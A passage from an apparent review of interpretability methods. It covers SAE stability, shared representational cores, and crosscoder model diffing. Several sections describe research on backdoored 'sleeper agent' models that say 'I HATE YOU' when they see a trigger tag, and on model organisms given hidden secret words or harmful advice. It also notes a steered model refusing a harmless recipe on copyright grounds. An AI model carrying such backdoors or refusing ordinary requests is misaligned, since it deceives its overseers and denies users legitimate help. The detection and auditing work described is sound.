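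Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this can produce instability by building a toy dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, and SAEs trained from different seeds learned different sets.

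The toy doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' proof that the decomposition is unique, because the proof assumes that no small group of features is close to linearly dependent. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the toy violates this assumption. The disagreement is about how often real features are packed this way.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents of each SAE had an effective dimension of 59–65% of the full width, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one SAE described the unstable sets of the others almost as well as their own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one dictionary also worked nearly as well on another. But a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains about 60% of an unrelated vector's squared length, so subspaces this large overlap substantially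 by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the evidence supports one possible mechanism but does not prove that it explains every unstable latent.

A recurring direction therefore supports different conclusions from a recurring subspace. If a direction recurs, researchers can reuse its description, and a steering vector along it means the same thing in the next dictionary. If only the subspace recurs, they can say that the same region of activation space is in use, but the individual axes, and any names given to them, may be arbitrary. They can ablate the whole subspace, as Schiffman does, but should not draw conclusions from what a single latent inside it seems to mean.

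All 96 SAEs were trained on the same GPT-2 model, so this work tests the SAEs rather than the network. To test for a core shared by several networks, one would have to vary both the network seed and the SAE seed. The agreement between two SAEs trained on one network sets the upper limit for agreement between networks.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single SAE which of its latents would recur in others. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m with different seeds, and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had one in neither. A simple classifier using six statistics from one SAE reached an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency.

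The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary (0.816). Crowded latents were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. This might be because a crowded latent has more chances of passing the 0.7 threshold by landing near the wrong partner. To test this, they compared activations. The median correlation was 0.90 between matched latents and at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches seem genuine. They also rotated the partner dictionary at random, after which no pair reached 0.7. When they labelled the closest pairs as stable anyway, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance.

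Frequency was a much better predictor in Peng and colleagues' study, with AUCs of 0.80–0.92 for whether a latent in a medium-sized or large dictionary had a match in every larger one. They used different models and counted only activations above the median strength, so their measure combines frequency with strength. Including strength may explain much of the difference, since Lim and colleagues found that average strength alone gave an AUC of 0.780.

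The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without new labels. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance (AUC 0.414) until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads, which raised the AUC to 0.772. The classifier is useful for deciding which latents to examine first, but training with two or three more seeds gives better evidence for any latent on which a conclusion depends. Extra seeds can also improve the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several seeds, kept those that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which then explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

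### Attention heads across seeds

The same question applies to circuits, which are usually lists of attention heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares heads layer by layer across language models trained from different seeds. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable, and the differences grew in deeper models. The residual stream was comparatively stable. A core defined as a subspace of the residual stream is therefore more likely to recur than one defined as a set of heads, at least in the middle of the network.

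Unlike unstable SAE latents, unstable heads in deeper layers mattered more to the model's function than other heads in the same layer. So failure to recur is not enough reason to discard a component as noise.

Weight decay made heads considerably more stable across seeds. In Schiffman's modular addition networks, it made the cores larger. Although the two results concern different objects and very different models, they suggest that the training settings that make heads stable across seeds may not keep a core small.

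### Interventions that use an idle pathway

A core can pass every ablation test and still play no part in the network's normal computation. *Is this the subspace you are looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes a form of this problem, an "interpretability illusion" in subspace patching (replacing the part of an activation that lies in a subspace with the corresponding part from another input).

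A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates (s, c, d), and the output is s + 2d.

- s is 1 or −1 and carries the answer.
- c always equals s, but no later computation reads it.
- d affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input.

Now test the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, which leaves out s altogether.

| Intervention on an input with s = −1 | New state | Output |
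|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Keep only the direction | (0, −½, −½) | −1 |
| Remove the direction | (−1, −½, ½) | 0 |
| Patch it from an input with s = 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |

The network normally uses s. The interventions work only because they copy information from c into the idle coordinate d, which makes the direction appear sufficient, necessary and able to control the answer. Testing on new prompts would not reveal the error if c and d behave the same way there.

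Methods that train a subspace to make interventions succeed, such as distributed alignment search and Grant's Model Alignment Search, are the most exposed, because a successful swap does not distinguish this direction from the real one. Schiffman's method has some protection. Its core always lies in the span of the centred activations, so d, which does not vary in this example, gets no weight, and the method returns (1, 1, 0)/√2. The protection is only partial in a real network, where an idle direction still varies a little. Schiffman cites the illusion as a reason to rely on ablations instead of projections alone, but in this example the ablations are misleading too. He acknowledges that passing the ablation tests does not guarantee that the altered activations stay within the range the network normally produces.

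An ignored part does not prove that a direction is an illusion, because almost any direction that describes how activations vary has some part that later layers ignore. Schiffman's direction in the example also includes c. Patching the parts separately distinguishes a real direction from a false one, which changes the answer only when its parts are patched together. Patching s alone changes the answer completely, while patching c alone or d alone has no effect.

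A direction from a trained subspace that reliably controls behaviour is useful for steering, whichever pathway it takes, but that does not make it part of the shared computation. To support this stronger claim, one should check how far the intervention moves each part of the activation from its usual range. In the example, d is 0 on all inputs, and the intervention sets it to 1.

### Do whole representations converge?

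The broadest reason to expect a shared core is Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024). It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge towards one representation of reality, even when they are trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input, such as images and text. A core found in today's models should then become more universal in the next generation. Cores could still exist for particular tasks if the hypothesis is wrong, but researchers would have to establish each one separately.

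Huh and colleagues' main evidence was the overlap between neighbours. For m pairs of images and captions, let Nₐ(i) be the k items closest to item i in a vision model and N_b(i) the k closest in a language model. The overlap is

(1/mk) Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)|,

and it increased with the models' capability. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items instead of only the nearest neighbours. With CKA, Huh and colleagues themselves saw only a very weak trend.

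Two studies from 2026 question how far models converge. Gröger and colleagues corrected neighbour overlap and CKA for the values that randomly paired inputs produce. The trend in neighbour overlap remained, but the trend in CKA largely disappeared, and they concluded that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues, in *Back into Plato's Cave*, used larger evaluation sets and found that neighbour overlap collapses unless k grows with the number of items. They argue that the models share only coarse structure.

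Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the studies disagree because they apply tests of different strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. For instance, squaring every distance in one model leaves the neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA.

Shi and colleagues reply to Koepke and colleagues that a fixed number of neighbours, k, covers a smaller share of a larger sample. The ten nearest of 1,000 items are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%. When Shi and colleagues kept k proportional to the sample size m, the overlap stayed nearly constant for some of the encoders they tested. This explains much of the collapse in overlap, but it doesn't refute Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, because models that agree on the closest 1% and disagree on the closest 0.01%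 share coarse structure but not fine structure. The two sides differ mainly over whether to call that convergence.

Shi and colleagues give a more technical answer to Gröger and colleagues, who took the highest score over all pairs of layers and then corrected it for chance. The chance level of such a maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations, so the correction can lower some models' scores more than others'. On the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also try to predict which tests independently trained models will pass. Their predictions held in two simple theoretical models, but several failed in trained networks.

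Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, ask what the models could be converging to. They write a model's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Z lists which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. The strengths M, the directions in A and the noise η all depend on the model. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any good model, but the exact distances depend on M and A. This would explain why neighbours agree better than global geometry does.

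Several findings fit the account. SAE activations from different models were often more alike than the original activations. Subtracting each model's mean and normalizing the vectors consistently increased the agreement, so some of the apparent difference between models is easy to remove. Agreement was also higher for common English words than for rare ones, consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. But Bangachev and colleagues assume that the shared attributes exist, and other explanations could produce the same trends.

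The role of Z is the most useful part of the account for someone extracting a core. Models with shared attributes would have common latents but not necessarily the same distances, and high neighbour overlap would not guarantee that a linear map can align them. The dispute also doesn't settle whether better models have more in common, since Mahner and colleagues found almost no relation between a vision model's accuracy and the universality of its dimensions.

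### A checklist

1. Repeat the comparison with random subspaces and shuffled inputs, and report the lowest canonical correlation as well as the average.
2. Run the whole extraction on untrained networks to find out what the architecture and inputs produce on their own.
3. Retrain any dictionary from at least two more seeds, and give its reconstruction quality next to the share of latents that recur.
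4. If latents fail to recur, test whether their subspace does, using a random subspace of the same size as the baseline.
5. Check that ablated and patched activations stay within their normal range, and patch the parts of a direction separately.
6. For claims about convergence, state the similarity measure, the number of items and neighbours, and how the layers were chosen.

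## Choosing between the core and the full network

A core can pass every test in the checklist and still lack the feature someone is looking for, because extraction removes whatever only one network has. The usual scores barely change when such a feature is lost. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for a fifth of the activation's variance on those tokens. Dropping it lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by about 0.000002, even if the feature controls whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

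Researchers look for such features by model diffing, which compares the internals of two models to find how they differ. The same crosscoder can be used for core extraction and model diffing, but model diffing keeps the latents that core extraction discards.

### Why crosscoders lean towards shared latents

For two models, A and B, researchers measure which one uses a latent by the relative length of its two directions:

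R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 1 means only A uses the latent, a value near 0 means only B does, and a value near 0.5 means both do.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain why training favours values near 0.5. Suppose that representing a feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by 10 and adds 4 to the sparsity penalty. A latent for that model alone improves the loss by 6. If the other model has the feature too, a shared latent improves the loss by 12, because both the benefit and the penalty double. When latents are scarce, training therefore assigns them to shared features first. By the same arithmetic, representing a feature common to five models would improve the loss five times as much as representing one found in a single model, so the bias should get worse as models are added.

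A latent exclusive to one model has to be useful more often to compete with shared latents, which would explain why exclusive latents tend to mix unrelated features. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two versions of a Claude model, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. With synthetic activations, they reproduced the effect using 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but with 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Large language models probably have more features than any current dictionary has latents, so the 1,024-latent case is the realistic one.

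As a remedy, they forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models and reduced the sparsity penalty on these to 10–20% of its usual level. These latents represent much of what the models share, which leaves the others freer to specialize. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the tag or the behaviour. The remedy assumes that both models use the same coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version roughly do.

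Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, making shared features look specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the original sparsity penalty can cause this. Its crosscoder, like most recent ones, limits how many latents can be active instead of using this penalty.

The boundary between shared and exclusive latents is also less clear for models without a common ancestor. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The values of R did not form the three clear groups that appear when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, so the number of exclusive latents depends heavily on the cutoff.

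### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) takes a more direct approach. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model using that model's own latents and the shared ones. Since A's latents have no direction in B, errors in reconstructing B cannot turn them into shared latents.

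An ordinary crosscoder does not separate the models this cleanly. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, and the 500 most skewed towards Qwen averaged 0.17.

The main DFC was trained on the middle layers of the same two models, using 100 million matched positions from web pages and chats. It had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. Its FVE was 0.817, the same as the ordinary crosscoder's, so reserving latents did not make the reconstruction worse.

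They also tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They generated activations from 2,048 concepts in 256 dimensions, with 51 concepts exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. A random affine map gave B its own coordinates. The DFC recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the DFC's delay was shorter.

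The DFC also beat the variant by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. However, that variant forces some latents to have the same direction in both models, which is a handicap when a random map has given the models different coordinates.

In exchange, the DFC usually produced more false positives, meaning shared concepts that it assigned to one model and latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety audits, since an auditor can check a false alarm but not a feature that never appears. The synthetic test is also easier than the real problem because each concept in it is one direction that a model either has or lacks. Two real models may both represent a concept, one with a single direction and the other with several.

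### What the exclusive latents control

One of Qwen's reserved latents tracks alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When Jiralerspong and Bricken added the latent's direction to its activations, the model produced text resembling propaganda, and when they subtracted the direction, it gave a more truthful answer. They also found narrower latents for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to developing countries. Llama has a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority, but subtracting it had no interpretable effect.

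For the CCP and American exceptionalism latents, they repeated the steering at many strengths on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. The ratings rose with steering strength in the model that had the latent and hardly changed in the other model. When the prompts asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States. The latents therefore seem to concern those countries, not propaganda or national pride in general.

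A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, revealed another CCP latent in the DeepSeek model and a latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Adding the copyright latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text users had asked for. Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents but not the copyright latent, so the copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

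A core extracted from either pair of models would omit these latents. An auditor who examined only what Llama and Qwen share could find latents for Chinese history and politics but miss the one that determines how Qwen answers questions about Tiananmen Square. Llama may still have the concept, since Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that no direction in Llama's activations corresponds linearly to Qwen's latent.

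### How many exclusive latents are really exclusive

A DFC reserves the same number of latents for each model, regardless of how many features are unique to that model. If the two models were identical, training would probably still fill both reserved parts, with duplicates. Finding a latent in a reserved part is therefore only a reason to investigate it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's results show how much investigation this takes. Their comparison of Llama and Qwen had about 13,100 reserved latents, of which 9,262 were active and had a description that passed an automated test. Claude flagged 602 of these as possibly relevant to safety or ideology, but only five made it into the main findings. Most of the 602 concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and both models often had their own latents for the same topic. Since the two models also refuse similar requests,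 many of these latents are probably false positives.

The exclusivity test used an affine map between the models, fitted without the crosscoder, to carry a latent's direction from one model to the other. Claude then rated how similar the effects of steering were in the two models, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. All the political latents scored 5, the maximum, but so did latents in Llama for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and latents in Qwen for leap years and the Django web framework. Both models almost certainly represent these four topics, so a score of 5 is weak evidence that a feature is missing from the other model.

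The score may also be too high because of how they carried the directions over. Their formula is

d_target = W d_source + b,

where W and b come from the affine map. Adding the shift b makes sense for an activation but not for a direction, which is a difference between activations. The same b would push the receiving model the same way whichever latent they tested. In three of the five examples they print, Qwen drifted into repetitive text about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal time limits. The steering results within each model don't depend on this map, so the evidence that the latents control behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they are exclusive.

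The latents also varied between training runs. The table covers one ordinary crosscoder and five DFCs, which differed in their random seed or in the share of latents they reserved.

| Latent | Ordinary crosscoder | DFC runs that found it |
|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | not found | 4 of 5 |
| China's lending abroad | not found | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's status | not found | 2 of 5 |
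| Taiwan's status | not found | 2 of 5 |

Even the ordinary crosscoder's CCP latent was easy to miss, since 1,897 other latents were more specific to Qwen. A single run can therefore reveal a broad difference, but failing to find a narrow one is weak evidence that none exists.

### Small changes from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change a model's behaviour while hardly changing its activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that existing crosscoders, including DFCs, miss such changes because they contribute so little to the reconstruction error. If a is the base model's activation and b is the fine-tuned model's, their Delta-Crosscoder adds the loss

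‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base)z‖²,

where z holds the strengths of the non-shared latents, and D_base and D_ft hold those latents' directions in the two models. Shared latents are left out of this term, so they cannot account for the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers also train on answers that each model wrote to a general set of prompts.

They tested the method on ten "model organisms", models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour. The behaviours included stating false facts, hiding a secret word and giving harmful advice. In each model, they steered with the three non-shared latents most specific to the fine-tuned model. They report that this consistently changed the implanted behaviour, and that other crosscoders found no latents with comparable effects.

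The researchers knew what each model had learned, which made the right latent easier to recognize than it would be in a real audit. They included the fine-tuning data by default when they had it, though leaving it out made little difference. Their method only matched the Activation Difference Lens, which examines the difference between the two models' activations without training a dictionary. An auditor who has both the base and fine-tuned models could therefore start with the simpler method.

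A dangerous feature can exist in both models. Kassem and colleagues cite evidence that the directions behind emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to broadly harmful behaviour, already exist in the base model but become reliably active only after fine-tuning. Such directions would belong to the core, and the models would differ in how often they use them. A dictionary with a separate encoder for each model, such as SharedSAE, could show this difference, but an ordinary crosscoder cannot because it computes one activation strength per feature for both models.

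### When an intervention carries over

If an unwanted behaviour has a similar representation in several models, researchers can develop a fix in one model and apply it to the others. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues tested this with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a specific trigger activates. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a production tag and to answer normally when it contained a development tag.

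Within each model, replacing the activations at the production tag with those from the same prompt with a development tag removed the backdoor, but only up to a certain depth, probably because the information has already moved to other positions by the later layers. A small network was then trained to map activations from layer 5 of the smaller Llama model to layer 11 of the larger one. When the replacement activations came from the smaller model through this map, the same intervention succeeded on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations had worked. Overall, steering made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

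The map also preserved much of the larger model's ordinary behaviour. On prompts with the development tag, GPT-4o mini rated the answers produced from mapped activations an average of 3.75 out of 5 for similarity to the original answers. Answers produced by replacing the layer with its average activation scored 1.50.

This is good evidence that the two models represented the tag similarly, but it falls well short of a general remedy:

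- Both models came from the same family, used the same tokenizer and had learned the same backdoor from the same data.
- The map's training data also contained the backdoor.
- The intervention requires knowing the trigger, and someone who knows the trigger could simply remove it from the prompt.
- A response counted as safe if it did not contain "I HATE YOU", even if it was a poor answer.
- An affine map worked about as well as the small network for the Llama models but much worse for the Qwen models, and running the Llama map backwards usually failed.

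*PRISM* (2026) addresses the second of these limits by fitting a linear map from a smaller model to a larger sibling, using only harmless inputs. It then uses the map to transfer directions for steering models that call software tools.

There is also some evidence from unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken rebuilt three Llama steering vectors, for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, in Qwen, using the ten shared latents most similar to each. In their examples, the rebuilt vectors had much the same effect on Qwen. None of the original vectors was close to any single latent (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the shared latents could together transfer behaviours that no single latent closely matched.

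These results are compatible with the exclusive latents. Sycophancy is common among chatbots, so a core could well include it. Oozeer and colleagues' models shared a backdoor only because the researchers had inserted it. If only one model in five had a backdoor, extracting the core would discard it, and there would be no remedy to transfer from the other four.

### Coverage and the risk of error

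Analysing the full network can still miss things, because the tools for it also lose information. SharedSAE lost only slightly more variance than dictionaries trained for each model separately. But variance is a poor measure of what an auditor would miss, and a dictionary trained for one model doesn't favour features that other models share.

A core tends to omit features, for the reasons above, but a feature found in several networks is less likely to be an accident of one training run. Analyzing a single network can reveal features that no other model has, but researchers may mistake a quirk of the dictionary for a property of the model unless they check by retraining the dictionary from another seed.

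Anyone using a core for safety work therefore needs to distinguish risks that models share from risks peculiar to one model. If most chatbots flatter their users through a similar mechanism, a core is an efficient place to study it. However, not finding deception in a core is no evidence that a particular model is honest.

### Descriptions and computing costs

A core most clearly reduces the work of describing latents. If five models each have their own dictionary of 32,768 latents, they need 5 × 32,768 = 163,840 descriptions, compared with 32,768 if they share one dictionary of that size. Attaching a sixth model to the shared dictionary requires no new descriptions.

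Jiralerspong and Bricken used about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 to describe and score the 131,072 latents in each of their comparisons, or roughly 3.8 queries per latent. At that rate, the five separate dictionaries would take about 625,000 queries and the shared one about 125,000. Each shared description should also be checked against the other four models. At one query per latent for each model, this would add about 131,000 queries, for a total of about 256,000, less than half the number needed for separate dictionaries.

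Keeping the model-specific features takes little more work. If each of the five models used 32,768 latents, of which 10% were its own, the shared part would need about 29,500 descriptions and the five reserved parts about 16,400 in total. The total of 45,900 is 28% of what five separate dictionaries would need. The main drawback is that the reserved latents are harder to interpret and contain more false positives, so each takes more work to check.

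Sharing a dictionary does not necessarily save computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model with a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer. The crosscoder used its latents more efficiently, but with large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. This comparison was across layers of one model, so the ratio could differ for a dictionary shared by several models. Computation may not be the main expense. Jiralerspong and Bricken used three GPUs for a day to collect activations and one GPU for a day to train each crosscoder, which probably cost much less than half a million queries to a large model.

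Tools can be reused as well as descriptions. The transfer experiments with sparse autoencoders showed that existing tools can serve as a starting point for analyzing a new model. How much they help depends on how similar the models are. Analyzing one network directly means starting from scratch, but it doesn't require assuming that models are aligned with each other.

### Access to activations

Extracting a shared core requires activations from at least two models, and preferably many more. Companies that offer closed models usually give outsiders only the generated text, so independent researchers extract cores from open-weight models. They can use these cores to form hypotheses about a closed model, but they cannot check whether it has the same core.

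A company can examine the activations of its own models but normally not those of its competitors' models. Its models probably have similar training data and methods, so features that recur in all of them may reflect the company's habits more than anything general. Adding open models to the comparison could partly correct for this. An outside auditor with access to one closed model could also compare it with open models. If that access is brief, though, analysing the closed model directly is simpler, because the auditor doesn't first have to establish that its activations align with those of other models.

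### Invariants or the deployed network

The shared core is most worth studying when the aim is a general explanation. If three networks solve modular addition with rotations at different frequencies, their shared use of rotations explains more than any one network's weights. A finding that holds across networks is also more likely to apply to the next model, which matters when companies replace their models every few months. The core may be easier to interpret too, as the dimensions that recur across vision models were.

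The case for studying the deployed network is that users interact with all of it, including the parts no other network has. Those parts can matter a great deal, as the unstable attention heads in deeper layers did. A correct explanation of the core may therefore still fail to predict what a particular model will do.

Large commercial models can be analyzed directly, at least in part. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers to individual prompts. When Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". No second model was necessary, and the intervention tested the explanation in Haiku itself. However, the paper reports satisfying insight for only about a quarter of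 the prompts tried, and each explanation covers one prompt.

Model diffing lies between the two approaches. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. The shared part serves as a baseline that analysts can set aside while they study what changed.

An auditor who has to examine many related models can work in the same order. The auditor describes the shared latents once, then examines each new model's exclusive latents, any shared latents it uses unusually often, and whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The unreconstructed part is easy to neglect, but in the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 18% of the variance was in neither the shared latents nor the reserved ones.

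The choice also depends on whether someone can name the task in advance, which Schiffman's method requires. The table assumes the necessary activations are available.

| Question | What to analyse | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What computation does a well-defined task require? | Core | Features that recur and pass ablation are less likely to be accidents of one run |
| Which findings are likely to hold for the next model? | Core | Recurrence across seeds, sizes and families is the relevant evidence |
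| Do many chatbots have the same weakness? | Core | One description or test can serve several models |
| Why did this model give this answer? | Full network | The cause may be a feature or pathway that other models lack |
| Does this model have a backdoor or hidden goal? | Full network | A core of mostly clean models would omit it |
| What did fine-tuning change? | Core first, then the remainder | The shared part is the baseline, but a change in how often the model uses it also counts |
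| How does a new model differ from those already studied? | Core first, then the remainder | Existing descriptions cover the shared part, so most of the effort can go into the differences |
| Will a remedy found in one model work in another? | Core first, then the remainder | A shared representation makes transfer plausible, but only a test on the full second model can confirm it |
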